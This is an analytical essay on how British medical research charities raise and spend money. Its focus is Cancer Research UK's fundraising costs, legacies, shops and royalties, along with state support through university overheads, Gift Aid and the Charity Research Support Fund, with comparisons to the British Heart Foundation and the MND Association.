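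A modest research budget can't be the whole explanation, because it affected every disease and charities dominate only a few. Across medicine as a whole, there is no sign that research has come to depend more on donors. Charities and trusts supplied about a fifth of British medical research money in 1961–62, counting buildings but not industry. Without Wellcome, which was allocating roughly £1m a year at the time, their share was about 16%. The equivalent figure for 2022 was 14%, but the two counts used different methods, so the small fall means little. In cancer, by contrast, charities supplied about 60% of the money in 1969 and 68% of direct funding in 2022.

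So heavy reliance on charity is more a feature of cancer research than of British medical research in general. It seems to have arisen because cancer is frightening and familiar, and because two organisations spent most of a century learning how to raise money. Charities for other causes worked under the same government and NHS but did much worse. The Mental Health Research Fund's income fell in 1962, and it was turning away projects it thought worth funding. The Office of Health Economics wondered whether some of the money then going to cancer and polio would do more good in mental health research.

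## How Cancer Research UK raises and spends its money

Cancer Research UK raised £735m in 2024/25, its highest income ever according to Civil Society's *Record income at Cancer Research UK, as legacies rise by £57m* (2025), and £696m in 2025/26. After paying for its fundraising and shops, it had £473m left for research, information and campaigning in the first year and about £415m in the second.

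The table compares what Cancer Research UK received from each source of income with what it spent to raise that money, using figures from its *Annual report and accounts 2024/25*.

| Source, 2024/25 | Income | Cost of raising it | Left after costs | Cost per £1 raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legacies | £287.6m | £28.8m | £258.8m | 10p |
| Donations | £190.6m | £61.4m | £129.2m | 32p |
| Event sponsorship | £51.8m | £39.1m | £12.7m | 75p |
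| Event entry fees and merchandise | £14.1m | £12.4m | £1.7m | 88p |
| Shops | £120.8m | £120.0m | £0.8m | 99p |
| Royalties and grants | £59.0m | none listed | £59.0m | – |
| Investments and other | £10.9m | £0.3m | £10.6m | 3p |

Legacies supplied 39% of the income but 55% of what was left after costs. Shops supplied 16% of the income but almost none of the remainder. The costs include £38m of shared spending on computers, personnel and head office. The charity divides this spending among the sources of income by measures such as headcount, so small differences between the rows don't mean much.

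Cancer Research UK reported that its total income from gifts, including legacies and event sponsorship, fell from £530m to £483m in 2025/26, while the cost of raising money rose from £130m to £140m. Small rises in trading and royalty income made up only part of the difference.

### Legacies

A legacy can be a fixed sum or a share of an estate, and the value of a share often depends on the price of a house. The charity counts a legacy as income once probate, the legal confirmation of a will, has been granted and it has enough information to value the gift. The cash can arrive much later, after the executors have sold the property. In March 2025 estates owed Cancer Research UK £276m that it had already counted as income, nearly as much as a year's legacies. It had not counted another £62m because the cases were in dispute or still waiting for probate. It also had an interest in 866 estates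 that somebody else, such as a surviving partner, could use for life, and it put no value on those.

The charity's relationship with a donor can begin long before it receives a legacy. It profiles a supporter called Doreen, who learned in 1998 that she had leukaemia. She used to volunteer in her local Cancer Research UK shop, and in 2015 she put the charity in her will. She was 69 when the accounts came out. The charity's pension scheme uses a life expectancy of nearly 89 for a woman of 65, so a legacy from someone Doreen's age may not fund research until the 2040s.

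This delay makes the cost of 10p per pound hard to interpret. The £28.8m that the charity spent on legacies in 2024/25 went partly on persuading people to include it in their wills, while most of the £287.6m it received in legacies came from people who had decided to give years earlier. If the charity stopped promoting legacies, its cost per pound would be lower for a decade or more before the income began to fall. According to Cancer Research UK's *Annual supporter update 2025/26*, 10,700 people pledged a gift in their will, thousands more than in the previous year, though they can still change their minds.

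Legacies caused most of the recent swings in the charity's income, although the thousands of estates that pay out each year keep them somewhat steady. They rose by a quarter in 2024/25, from £231m to £288m, which accounts for £57m of the £67m increase in gifts. Part of the rise came from faster processing of probate applications, which brought forward money that the charity would have received anyway. Another part came from the estate of the Lovat Barclay family, a gift that the charity called "transformational" without giving its size.

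If Cancer Research UK's legacies are similar in size to those left to Macmillan Cancer Support, its £288m came from roughly 7,000 or 8,000 people. Macmillan, which helps people living with cancer, received 3,076 legacies worth £129m in 2025, according to Civil Society's *Macmillan’s income hits record level after £22m legacy gift*. The average was £42,000, or £35,000 without the single gift of £22.4m.

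### Regular giving and other donations

More than 875,000 people gave regularly to Cancer Research UK in 2024/25. The supporter update reports £65m from regular givers. It is headed 2025/26, but its Race for Life figures match the previous year's accounts, so the £65m is probably for 2024/25 too. If so, the average regular giver gave about £74 that year, or £6 a month, and one legacy of £35,000 is worth about 470 years of giving at that rate.

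Cancer Research UK relies mainly on gifts left in wills. Regular gifts, such as monthly direct debits, supplied only about 9% of its income, enough to fund two months of its research.

A monthly direct debit continues until the donor cancels it, so the charity can forecast next year's total fairly well. The other £125m or so of donations includes one-off gifts, large gifts from rich people and foundations, and money from companies and sponsorship websites. The retailer TK Maxx has raised more than £50m over twenty years, and a partnership with Omaze, a prize-draw company, brought in £3.5m in 2024/25. Stand Up To Cancer, a campaign with Channel 4, has a live television broadcast only every other year, and its income fell in 2024/25 because there was no broadcast. Income from giving websites and social media challenges also fell, which Cancer Research UK attributes to a saturated market. Tax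 relief on gifts, known as Gift Aid, added £35.6m to the charity's income that year.

New regular givers are expensive to find. The charity pays professional fundraising companies to recruit them door to door and at private sites, and checks on those companies with mystery shoppers and follow-up calls. It bears the cost in the year it recruits a donor, but a donor who gives £6 a month may take a long time to repay it. In 2024/25 the charity spent less on face-to-face recruitment and on marketing to regular givers, and the total cost of raising donations fell from £67m to £61m. The lower spending made that year's accounts look better, but it may leave the charity with fewer regular givers a few years later.

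The charity received 991 complaints about fundraising in 2024/25, slightly more than the year before, and 44 people used the Fundraising Regulator's opt-out service to stop it contacting them. These numbers are low for an organisation with so many supporters.

### Events

Race for Life is the charity's best-known event. Cancer Research UK's *Race for Life 2026* advertises more than 200 events of 3km to 10km between May and July, some of them through mud. People enter alone or in groups and set up a web page where friends can sponsor them. In 2024/25 Race for Life had 259,000 entrants, up from 253,000, and raised about £37m, an average of £143 each. The charity's accounts profile an earlier entrant, John, who learned in 2020 that he had advanced bowel cancer. In 2023 he walked 5km in fancy dress with his daughter and son-in-law, and they raised about £300.

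Income arrives soon after people sign up, so the charity knows within months how an event has done. But events are expensive. Together they brought in £51.8m of sponsorship and cost £39.1m, which left about 25p of each sponsored pound to spend on cancer. Entry fees and merchandise added only £1.7m after costs.

The case for events depends partly on their later effects. A runner may start a monthly gift or eventually leave the charity money in a will, and advertising for Race for Life also promotes the charity to people who never enter. These effects are plausible, but the charity's accounts record each source of income separately and can't show how many legacies resulted from someone taking part in a race.

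### Shops

Trading brought in £135m in 2024/25 and made a surplus of about £3m, mostly from event fees and merchandise. The roughly 600 shops took £120.8m and had costs of £120.0m, leaving a surplus of £0.8m, down from £3.6m the year before. In 2025/26 trading as a whole lost about £1m, with income of £140m and costs of £141m.

These results are worse than they look, because the shops get their second-hand stock free and depend on volunteers. Cancer Research UK has more than 26,000 registered volunteers, in shops and elsewhere, and does not put a value on their time in its accounts. The minimum wage for its paid shop workers rose by 9.8% in 2024/25. Sales of donated goods fell by about 3% in comparable shops, as fewer people visited the high street and more bought second-hand or cheap new clothes elsewhere.

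Cancer Research UK plans to close around 90 shops by May 2026 and up to 100 more by April 2027, leaving about 320 on the high street, according to its *Reshaping our retail operations*. It also plans to open 12 out-of-town superstores and stop selling donated goods online. The changes could affect about 600 staff and up to 3,000 volunteers, according to Tameside Correspondent's *Charity set to close its Stalybridge shop* (2025).

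The closures were continuing in September 2026, when the charity announced that it would also shut two of its three distribution centres, according to Civil Society's *Cancer Research UK to close two retail distribution centres amid shops review*. The charity estimates that superstores make more than seven times the profit of "some of our shops", but this is a weak comparison because some of its shops make hardly any profit.

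Cancer Research UK expects changes to its shops to raise about £12.4m more over five years, according to *Changes to our shops*, a message to its volunteers. That is about £2.5m a year, enough to fund two days of the charity's research. The plan looks more like a way to avoid losses than a new source of money.

Other charities have the same problem. The British Heart Foundation lost £3.3m on its 651 shops in 2025/26 and plans to close 150 of them, according to Civil Society's *British Heart Foundation reports net retail loss*. Shops may still be worth having if they lead to other gifts, as Doreen's may have done. If so, closing them will also cost charities some legacies decades from now, and nobody will be able to trace that loss to the closures.

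### Royalties

When researchers funded by the charity discover something useful, its commercial arm, Cancer Research Horizons, can license the discovery to a company in return for a share of sales. Royalties and grants came to £59m in 2024/25, down from £76m. Only £2.3m of the £59m came from government grants. Licensing brought in £65m in 2025/26.

Royalties don't require street fundraising, but they depend on a few drugs and their patents. Abiraterone, a treatment for prostate cancer, earned the charity £21m in 2023/24 and £11m the following year, after its patent expired and other companies began selling cheaper copies. Replacing the lost £10m would take a year of donations from about 135,000 average regular givers. Royalties from olaparib, another cancer drug, are falling for the same reason, but those from capivasertib, which went on sale in 2023, are growing.

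A charity knows years ahead when a patent will expire, and Cancer Research UK described the fall in abiraterone sales as expected. Planning the next successful drug is much harder. The charity also has to share its royalties with others who helped with the discoveries. In 2024/25 it passed on £10m, which it counted as research spending.

### The pence-in-the-pound figure

Cancer Research UK tells donors that 78p of every £1 donated in 2024/25 was "available to beat cancer", and 75p in 2025/26. It calculates these figures by taking all income except trading, subtracting the cost of raising funds, and expressing what is left as a share of that income. In 2024/25, £600m less £130m left £470m, or 78%. In 2025/26, £556m less £140m left £416m, or 75%.

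The £600m includes royalties and investment income, which are not donations and cost almost nothing to raise. The figure would be about 76p for 2024/25 and 71p for 2025/26 if it counted only gifts. Including the shops and other trading lowers it further, to 64p and 60p.

The charity leaves trading out because its shops operate like other retail businesses, and because this makes the figure comparable with those of charities that have no shops. This is mostly fair, since shoppers get goods for their money and don't expect 78% of it to go to science. Shops that cover their costs also take nothing from donors. The argument became slightly weaker in 2025/26, when trading lost about £1m and other income had to cover the loss.

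The figure is also a poor guide to whether fundraisers are becoming more efficient. It rose from 76p in 2023/24 to 78p in 2024/25, which the charity put down to large legacies and philanthropic gifts. If legacies had stayed at the previous year's level, with 2024/25 costs, it would have remained at 76p. The fall to 75p came from smaller gifts and higher spending on marketing, new kinds of fundraising and the charity's computer systems. Some of that spending may pay off later, but it counts in the figure as money lost to cancer research now.

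"Beating cancer" also covers more than research, so not all of the 78p goes directly to laboratories. In 2024/25 it included £34m for patient information and campaigning, and the £403m spent on research included £20m for administration, such as organising the review of grant applications. These are reasonable expenses for a cancer charity, and a research charity that skipped the reviews would waste far more than £20m.

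In 2024/25, 37p of every pound Cancer Research UK spent went on fundraising and trading. By comparison, Britain's medical research charities spent just over a tenth of their income on administration and appeals in the early 1960s. Of Cancer Research UK's 5,169 staff in 2024/25, 3,292 worked in fundraising and trading, although its grants also supported more than 2,800 researchers and technicians at other institutions. The chief executive earned £288,000 before pension contributions, and 380 employees earned more than £60,000, up from 312 a year earlier.

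Cancer Research UK defends its executives' pay by saying it needs capable people to run an organisation of its size, and it sets their salaries well below those of similar jobs in business. The stronger defence of its fundraising is that the £130m it spent in 2024/25 helped to bring in £530m. Cutting the budget would raise the pence-in-the-pound figure but could easily leave less for scientists. Dropping events would have raised that figure that year but cost the charity £12.7m. To judge whether it spends too much, a donor would need to know what the last million pounds spent on fundraising brought in, but the accounts give only averages.

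### Money committed and money spent

The charity publishes two figures for research each year, the amount it committed and the amount it spent. It committed £419m and spent £403m in 2024/25, and committed £441m and spent £416m in 2025/26. The committed figure includes each new grant in the year the charity formally awards it, even if the scientists will receive the money over five years. The spent figure is what the charity paid out during the year, whenever it awarded the grants.

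Cancer Research UK can commit money to a grant years before paying it all out. It awarded £2.9m to King's College London in 2020/21, and would normally count the full amount as committed in that year. It paid £0.7m of this in 2024/25 and had £0.4m still to pay the year after. But the charity awards money one year at a time to the institutes whose core costs it covers, so its accounts record the planned £173m investment in its Cambridge institute year by year over seven years.

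Some awards also depend on a yearly review or a scientific milestone, and the charity does not count the later payments until the scientists meet the condition. In March 2025 it owed £441m on firm awards and had promised a further £500m on conditional ones, together more than two years of research spending. It had £320m in usable cash and investments, enough to cover all its spending for about five months.

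So the charity depends on future donations to pay for much of the research it has already promised. It could revise future payments on the conditional awards if its income fell badly. It cancelled none of its earlier conditional commitments in 2024/25.

Cancer Research UK ran a planned deficit in 2025/26, which it met from reserves. Its total spending of £755m, including £441m committed to research, was £59m more than its income. About £25m of that gap was research funding it had promised but not yet paid.

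The charity also says it passed its target of spending £1.5bn on research over the five years to March 2026. The target was not very demanding, because its reported spending for four of those years, excluding 2022/23, adds up to £1.6bn.

### Large gifts and the loss of a single donor

Cancer Research UK also seeks large gifts from rich people through its More Research, Less Cancer campaign, which it launched publicly in February 2024. The campaign's target is £400m, and it had raised more than £260m by September 2026. The charity calls it the largest philanthropic campaign by a British charity. The former chancellor Jeremy Hunt is one of the campaign's ambassadors, and it has a fundraising committee in Monaco.

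The campaign had passed the halfway mark by July 2025, so it raised at most about £60m in the next fourteen months. At that pace it would need nearly three more years to reach £400m. Large donors therefore seem to be promising the charity something like £50m a year, about 7% of its income. That is not far short of the £65m from 875,000 regular givers, though there are far fewer large donors. The 2024/25 accounts list about twenty "principal supporters" and a larger number of other major donors, trusts and companies.

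The largest gifts the charity has publicly described are around £10m. The Garfield Weston Foundation gave £10m for young companies developing cancer treatments, and the Oak Foundation gave £8m for research on cancers in children and young people. In October 2026 the ALBORADA Trust, founded by the racehorse breeder Kirsten Rausing, gave £9m to pay for six research fellows (Civil Society, *Cancer Research UK announces £9m gift from charitable funder*, 2026). Cancer Research UK agreed to match the gift and pay for six more, so the gift also determined how the charity would spend £9m of its own money. Much of that money presumably came from people who had never heard of the fellowships.

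Without the Garfield Weston gift, the charity's income for 2024/25 would have been 1.4% lower, a loss equal to about nine days of research spending. Some donors keep their gifts private, so there may be larger ones. But even a donor who gave £20m every year, twice the largest gift the charity has described, would supply less than 3% of its income. A very large legacy could exceed that, as Macmillan's did. Donors can't withdraw a legacy after death, but the charity could come to rely on one that large and then not receive another.

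Large donors have little formal power over the charity either. Two of its trustees appear in its lists of major supporters, but the trustees together gave only £38,877 in 2024/25. Donors can attach conditions to their gifts, and £68m of the £530m given that year was for a particular purpose, such as one type of cancer or one region. The trustees could decide how to use the rest.

The charity's largest known single source of income was a drug, abiraterone, which brought in £21m in 2023/24, twice as much as the largest gift the charity has described. That income fell by nearly half within a year, but the charity still increased its research spending.

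## What the state pays so that charities can fund research

Cancer Research UK could manage without its largest donor far more easily than without the taxpayer. The state adds tax relief to donors' gifts and helps pay for the university laboratories where many of the charity's scientists work. Very little of this support appears in the charity's accounts as government grants, so it is easy to overlook how much public money goes into the research it funds.

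### Overheads and full economic cost

When a charity gives a university a research grant, it normally pays only the direct costs, such as a scientist's salary and the chemicals for the experiments. The university has to pay for the rest, including heating, building upkeep, the finance and personnel offices, and part of its permanent staff's time. The sum of all these costs is the project's full economic cost.

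Wellcome's *Overheads policy* sets out this rule for British universities and notes that other British medical research charities follow it. But Wellcome lets small charities and organisations in poorer countries ask for overheads. These generally have no British block grant to cover overheads, so the rule seems to depend more on the state's willingness to pay them than on principle.

Charities defend the rule mainly by pointing to their donors. *Defeating cancer together*, a position paper from the Institute of Cancer Research, a specialist university institution in London, argues that donors expect their money to go directly to research. This is plausible, since an appeal for a new cancer drug will probably raise more than an appeal for building maintenance. When the government first offered to help with overheads, the AMRC argued instead that universities should set their prices with two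 facts in mind: charities mostly respond to scientists' own proposals, and they generally don't seek to own the inventions that result. This argument applies better to a small charity than to Cancer Research UK, which has a large income from licences.

Other funders usually pay a larger share of the cost, though not all of it. UKRI's policy is to pay 80% of the eligible costs of a standard grant, according to its *Research financial sustainability* (2025). In practice the research councils cover less than that. *Annual TRAC 2024-25* (2026), published by the Office for Students, the regulator of English universities, compares what 150 British universities received from each type of funder with the full cost of the work. The figures cover every subject and leave out block grants.

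| Funder, 2024/25 | Paid to universities | Full economic cost | Share of cost paid | Gap per £1 paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British charities | £1,379m | £2,465m | 55.9% | 79p |
| Research councils | £3,063m | £4,371m | 70.1% | 43p |
| Other government departments | £1,802m | £2,269m | 79.4% | 26p |
| European Union | £345m | £619m | 55.7% | 79p |
| Industry and others | £1,547m | £2,059m | 75.2% | 33p |

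Universities must add more money in total to projects funded by the research councils (£1.3bn) than to those funded by charities (£1.1bn), because the councils fund more research. But for each pound of funding, they must add nearly twice as much when it comes from a charity as when it comes from a council.

These gaps are larger than the cash that universities lose. Full economic cost includes what universities spend in the year plus a margin for maintaining and renewing buildings and equipment. Across all their activities, this margin came to £3.9bn in 2024/25, about 7% of the full economic cost. Universities had an operating surplus of £1.4bn before the margin was counted as a cost, and a deficit of £2.5bn after. A university can go without the margin for years, though its laboratories will slowly get worse. Even if the cost of charity research were reduced by 7%, charities would still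 be paying only about 60% of it.

Courses for overseas students and others who receive no public funding, which help to fill the gap, made a surplus of £4.1bn.

### The Charity Research Support Fund

The government set up the Charity Research Support Fund in 2006 to cover part of these overheads in England. According to the Institute of Cancer Research's paper, the fund began at £135.5m a year and ministers hoped to raise it to £270m by 2010/11. It never reached that amount. The UK Clinical Research Collaboration put the fund at £203.5m in 2021/22. Similar schemes added £26.2m in Scotland, about £3.8m in Wales and £3.4m in Northern Ireland, for a total of about £237m.

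The partnership estimated that 80% of this money supported health research. After adjustment for inflation, the health part fell by about a tenth, from £210m in 2014 to £199m in 2018 and £190m in 2022. The partnership used the same 80% for all three years, so the health part fell because the whole fund lost value, not because money moved away from medicine.

Research England, the part of UKRI that distributes block grants to English universities, gave the fund £219m in 2025/26 and has set aside £223m for 2026/27, a rise of 1.88% (Research England, 2026). Sixteen years after the target date, the fund is still £47m short of the original goal, even before allowing for inflation.

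According to UKRI's *QR Charity Support Fund technical guide*, Research England divides the fund among universities in proportion to their average income from charities over the past four years. Universities in inner London get an extra 12% weighting and those in outer London 8%. Only money that scientists won in open competition counts, so a gift to a laboratory the donor picked doesn't bring it any support from the fund.

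The formula also covers research outside medicine and counts grants from foreign charities. A new charity in another field could therefore bring some of this public money to the universities it funds, provided it let scientists compete for its grants.

Research England fixes the size of the fund in advance, so each grant gets less support when charities give more. Universities received 33p for every £1 of eligible charity income in 2008/09 but only 18p in 2025, according to the Institute of Cancer Research. Charities more than doubled their funding between the fund's introduction and 2023, while the government added little. In 2024/25 the fund covered roughly a quarter of the costs that charity grants left unpaid at universities in England and Northern Ireland.

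### The argument over who should pay

Universities say they are starting to limit their applications for charity funding. In a survey of research managers in Universities UK's *Research at risk* (2025), which had 86 responses, 41% said their institutions were placing restrictions on applying to certain kinds of funder, up from 29% a year earlier. Charities were the funders they mentioned most (55%), mainly because charities cover so little of the cost of research. Some managers also objected to schemes that expect a university to match the funding or offer the scientist a permanent job.

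Universities UK represents universities and wants more money for them, and the managers who replied may be the most worried ones. Charities were already telling Times Higher Education in 2015 that universities were having to reject their grants, when the fund added about a quarter to each one. Universities have continued to take a lot of charity money, and they hosted 87% of the research that AMRC members funded in 2024. The restrictions may still do harm if they stop good scientists at poorer universities from applying.

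Universities have less to spare than they used to. The UK government's October 2025 white paper, *Post-16 Education and Skills*, reported that 44% of institutions had forecast a deficit for 2024/25. The Institute of Cancer Research's *Create a sustainable funding model for research in universities* puts the share for 2025/26 at nearly half. Universities expect their finances to recover after that, but the Office for Students considers their assumptions too optimistic.

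The Institute of Cancer Research was already running a deficit when MPs debated cancer funding in 1969. It is unusually exposed because it gets more than 60% of its research grant income from charities, and these grants fall about £26m a year short of the cost of the research. The fund supplies £8.7m, and the institute must find the other £17m without the fees from overseas undergraduates that support research elsewhere. *The Charity Research Support Fund* (Richards, 2025), a case for reform by the institute's advocacy manager, puts the gap at 43p for every £1 from a charity. This understates the gap, which is 43p for every £1 of cost, or about 75p for every £1 of grant.

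The institute wants the government to restore the rate of 33p, which would cost another £176m a year. As a cheaper alternative, it suggests capping the charity income that counts towards each university's share. With a cap of £70m, an extra £68.4m would raise the allocations of 112 institutions by 80%. The Institute of Cancer Research would itself gain about £7m.

The three largest recipients, which now share £96m, would pay for part of this. Each gets more than £28m and would be limited to about £23m. The institute calls their losses modest and points out that Research England already caps several of its other funds. But the three get 44% of the money because they win about 44% of the eligible grants, after the London weighting. Under a cap, the same cancer project would attract less public support at a large university than at a small one, which is hard to justify if the fund exists to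 cover overheads.

Ministers accept that there is a problem but have not agreed to pay to fix it. In the white paper they promised to work with charities on recovering more of the cost of their grants, and to keep block grants alongside project grants. They also accepted that the country might end up with less research, but on a sounder financial footing. Lord Vallance, the science minister, told Parliament in December 2025 that Research England was reviewing the fund and that any change to the formula would wait for the review's findings, as recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Charity Research Support Fund* (2025). Research England then made no significant changes to its formulas for 2026/27. The wider review of block grants runs to 2030, according to Kernohan's *Research England funding allocations, 2026-27*.

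The Academy of Medical Sciences (2025) asked the government to reverse the fall in the real value of block grants. The government has said only that universities' core grant will grow in line with expected inflation, which would stop the fall but not make up for past losses.

Charities could pay the full cost themselves, but they would have to support fewer scientists. If they had spent the same £1,379m in 2024/25 on projects whose full cost they covered, they would have paid for 44% less research. Universities would have had about £1.1bn more to spend. They might have put some of that into research of their own choosing, but a university in deficit could just as easily have spent it on something else, such as keeping a history department open.

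The state also sometimes gives charities money directly. In June 2026 the NIHR announced £37m for medical research charities to support early-career scientists in England, according to fundsforNGOs' *NIHR Awards £37M to Charities Supporting Early Career Researchers* (2026). It also gave charities emergency help during the pandemic.

### Tax relief on gifts and wills

Gift Aid lets a charity reclaim the 20% basic-rate tax a donor has paid on a gift, so £100 becomes £125. Donors who pay tax at higher rates can claim further relief for themselves, worth £25 on the same gift at the 40% rate and £31.25 at the 45% rate. The state therefore pays £25 of the £125 if the donor is a basic-rate taxpayer, and £56.25 if the donor pays the 45% rate.

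Cancer Research UK received £35.6m through Gift Aid in 2024/25, enough to fund about a month of its research. That required about £142m of gifts from taxpayers. Unlike the Charity Research Support Fund, Gift Aid has no fixed budget, so the state pays more when people give more.

Legacies to charity are exempt from inheritance tax, which normally takes 40% of the part of an estate above a tax-free threshold. Most estates are too small to owe the tax, so the exemption makes no difference to them. For a taxable estate, it can cover much of the cost of a legacy, particularly because the rate on the rest drops to 36% if at least a tenth of the taxable part goes to charity.

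Suppose someone dies with £500,000 above the threshold. If they leave it all to their children, the state takes £200,000 and the children get £300,000. If they leave £50,000 to Cancer Research UK, the state takes 36% of the remaining £450,000, which is £162,000, and the children get £288,000. The charity's £50,000 therefore costs the family £12,000 and the state £38,000. This exemption may be worth more to the charity than Gift Aid, but its accounts can't show how many of its legacies came from taxable estates.

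Charity shops that mainly sell donated goods also get 80% off business rates, the local tax on commercial property. Cancer Research UK's shops barely broke even in 2024/25 and would almost certainly have lost money without the discount.

### Following a £100 donation

The table tracks a £100 Gift Aid donation from a basic-rate taxpayer to Cancer Research UK. It uses the charity's average costs for 2024/25, the average share of costs that charities pay at British universities, and the Charity Research Support Fund's latest rate of 18p.

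| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| The donor gives | £100 |
| Gift Aid adds | £25 |
| Fundraising takes 32p of each £1 | −£40 |
| Patient information, campaigning and running the grants system take | −£11 |
| The university receives a grant of | £74 |
| The full economic cost of the research is | £132 |
| The Charity Research Support Fund pays | £13 |
| The university must find | £45 |

The £100 gift leads to £132 of research. The donor's money pays for £59 of this, Gift Aid for £15, the support fund for £13 and the university for £45. Taxpayers fund Gift Aid and the support fund, so they supply at least a fifth of the total. Their share is higher still because some of the university's £45 comes from its general block grant.

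A legacy of £100 would support slightly more research. It doesn't qualify for Gift Aid, but the charity spends only about 10p per £1 on raising legacies, so around £79 would reach the university and support about £141 of research.

These are averages, and the next £100 might work out differently. Some of a university's costs, such as maintaining its buildings, don't rise each time it takes on another scientist, so the extra cost of one more project may be well below £132. The support fund is also fixed, so an extra grant gives its university a slightly larger share over the following years and leaves less for the others. If donors gave more to every research charity, the state would automatically pay more Gift Aid but nothing more towards overheads.

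### The Francis Crick Institute

The Crick is the largest case of the state and charities sharing an institute's running costs.

The MRC, Cancer Research UK and Wellcome set up the Francis Crick Institute with University College London, Imperial College London and King's College London. They launched the project in 2007 in response to an independent review of how Britain funded health research, according to the profile *The Francis Crick Institute*. The Crick brought together the MRC's National Institute for Medical Research and Cancer Research UK's London Research Institute. The six partners shared the cost of the new building, about £650m, and the MRC paid the most.

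Cancer Research UK, the MRC and Wellcome now pay the Francis Crick Institute's core costs. In July 2022 they promised £1bn over seven years. Times Higher Education's *No extra money for Crick despite Johnson’s ‘billion pounds’ pledge* found that this looked like a renewal of existing support, and that taxpayers would provide less than half. Cancer Research UK would pay £458m and the MRC £406m, which left about £140m for Wellcome. The Crick's *£1billion invested in the future of UK discovery science* (2022) presents the money as a new investment, and Boris Johnson, then prime minister, said in a video that "we" had put in another billion pounds, working with other institutions.

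The MRC's £406m averages £58m a year, almost exactly what it paid in 2021/22, which meant a cut in real terms because prices rose fast in 2022. Cancer Research UK's contribution averages £65m a year, up from £38m in 2021/22. If the two sets of figures cover the same costs, the state's share of core funding has fallen from 55% to 41%, and Cancer Research UK has replaced the MRC as the largest funder.

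The £65m is also about what Cancer Research UK's 875,000 regular givers donate in a year. Their money helps pay for lighting and cleaning as well as experiments, which weakens the claim that donors would never accept paying for such things, though probably few of them have thought about it.

The Crick is a separate charity with its own trustees, so none of its funders can run it as a department. No funder supplies half of its core money, which limits what any one of them can demand. But Cancer Research UK and the MRC each pay more than two-fifths, and the institute could not continue at its present size if either left. Hundreds of thousands of people give to Cancer Research UK, but the Crick receives their money through that one charity, and a large number of donors doesn't protect a laboratory if the charity decides to stop funding it.

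### Whether charity and state money displace each other

Charities might add little to research if ministers spend less on cancer because they know donors will pay. They might also attract public money, for instance by training a young scientist who later wins state grants.

Research Professional News reported the AMRC's claim that charity-funded research had attracted billions of pounds of further public funding over twenty years. One of the AMRC's examples is Andrew Pollard, who received charity support early in his career and went on to direct the Oxford Vaccine Group, part of the university that developed a Covid-19 vaccine with AstraZeneca.

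Adding up the public grants that followed charity grants can't show that the charity grants led to them. Charities try to pick the best scientists, who would probably have won public money anyway. Pollard's career shows that charities can spot talent, but not what he would have done without them. A fairer test would compare how much state funding later went to people who narrowly won a charity fellowship and to people who narrowly missed one.

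Ball (2017), then a policy manager at the AMRC, called the Charity Research Support Fund fundamental to universities' ability to attract charity investment. A university that can recover some of its overheads is more willing to host a charity's project. Charity grants also attract public money in one narrow sense, since a university that wins more of them gets more from the fund, but this only moves public money between universities. Between 2008/09 and 2025, the state's contribution for each charity pound nearly halved.

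The 2022 figures for cancer fit the idea of displacement better. Charities put 32% of their direct research funding into cancer and the state only 8%, although cancer causes about a quarter of deaths in Britain. Heart disease also received a larger share of charities' direct funding (about 10%) than of the state's (3%).

This doesn't prove that charities displaced state funding. The research councils choose many projects for their scientific quality and don't aim to match spending to deaths. A scientist with a good idea about tumours can apply to Cancer Research UK first, so fewer such proposals may reach the councils. The disease totals also leave out some state money that supports cancer research.

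Some displacement may even be useful. Research on lung diseases and mental health relies mostly on the state. If donations for cancer research let the government spend more on these fields, patients with diseases that attract fewer donations benefit too. The arrangement would become a problem for cancer patients if donations fell, because the government would have to replace them with money it had become used to spending elsewhere.

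State funding does not necessarily put donors off. American donors gave generously to medical research in the early 1960s, even though their government was spending far more on it than Britain's was.

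## Heart disease and motor neurone disease: who decides where gifts go

Donors to a British research charity choose the disease when they choose the charity, but other people make most of the later decisions. Trustees and staff divide the money between research and other work, and scientists then choose the projects. A rich person who funds a field alone can make all these decisions.

### The British Heart Foundation

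The British Heart Foundation dates its research from about 1961, nearly sixty years after the Imperial Cancer Research Fund opened. It is now the second-largest donor-funded charity in British medical research. It raised £175.3m in 2025/26 after deducting the costs of its shops, according to its *Annual Report and Accounts 2026* (2026). Legacies supplied £105.5m of this, or 60%, and other fundraising £62.1m. Shops, investments and smaller sources brought in £7.8m.

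The Charity Commission's *British Heart Foundation* page lists an income of £410.6m for 2024/25, more than twice the charity's own figure of £181.0m. The Commission's figure includes £237.5m from trading, nearly all of which went on running the shops. Shop profits fell by more than £15m that year, according to Civil Society's *BHF's retail profits plummet as fundraising reaches record high* (2025). This outweighed a 22% rise in money from events, rich donors, companies and other fundraising.

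The foundation awarded £103m in new research grants in 2025/26. It also spent £54m on health information and support and £50m on raising future income. In total it spent £25m more than it raised, as planned, and covered the gap from reserves. A donor who gives in the hope of a new heart drug therefore also helps to pay for health advice. Few donors would object, but the trustees decided how much to spend on research and advice.

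### How a rare disease found a million donors

Motor neurone disease (MND) damages the brain and spinal cord and leaves people unable to move, speak, swallow and eventually breathe. About 5,000 people in the UK have it at any time, and there is no cure. Volunteers with personal experience of the disease founded the MND Association in 1979.

In July 2026 the MND Association (2026) announced that it had become the tenth-largest charity funder of research in the UK, by average spending between 2023 and 2025. It had spent more than £10m a year on research for two years. Cancer Research UK spends about forty times as much. The MND Association planned to double its investment by 2030.

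Research is not the association's main expense. It awarded £9.3m in research grants in 2024, according to the MND Association's *Annual Report and Consolidated Financial Statements* (2025), and spent £26.4m on all its charitable work, according to the Charity Commission's *Motor Neurone Disease Association* page. Much of the rest went on care and support, including £3.1m in grants to patients and their families for things like wheelchair accessories and home adaptations. Its income that year was £40.8m, of which £35.6m came from donations and legacies.

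Personal loss helps explain why such a rare disease attracts so much money. Every day six people in the UK learn they have MND and another six die of it, so the number of patients stays small. But about 2,200 families lose someone each year, and some of them raise money for decades.

Well-known patients have drawn support from people with no family connection to the disease. Rob Burrow, a rugby league player for Leeds Rhinos, became a patron of the MND Association and died of MND in June 2024. His former teammate Kevin Sinfield has run a series of long-distance challenges. The fifth, in 2024, involved more than 50km a day and raised over £1.4m for several MND charities, according to MND Scotland's *Annual Report & Accounts* (2025). The sixth raised more than £1.2m in December 2025, the MND Association reported. In Scotland, the family and friends of the rugby international Doddie Weir have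 kept up the fundraising he began. The My Name'5 Doddie Foundation's *Doddie Aid hits two million again* reports more than £2m from its latest mass exercise challenge and a sponsored cycle ride.

The association also advised the writers of *Coronation Street*, a television soap, on a story about a character with MND who died in September 2024. It followed the story with advertisements about real patients, two of whom have since died.

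Charities that rely on public figures have to keep finding new ones. The MND Association's members' magazine, *Thumbprint Spring/Summer 2026* (2026), describes Sinfield's next run as his "final challenge". The association could manage without the £1.2m in sponsorship, which is only about 3% of its yearly income, but the publicity may be harder to replace.

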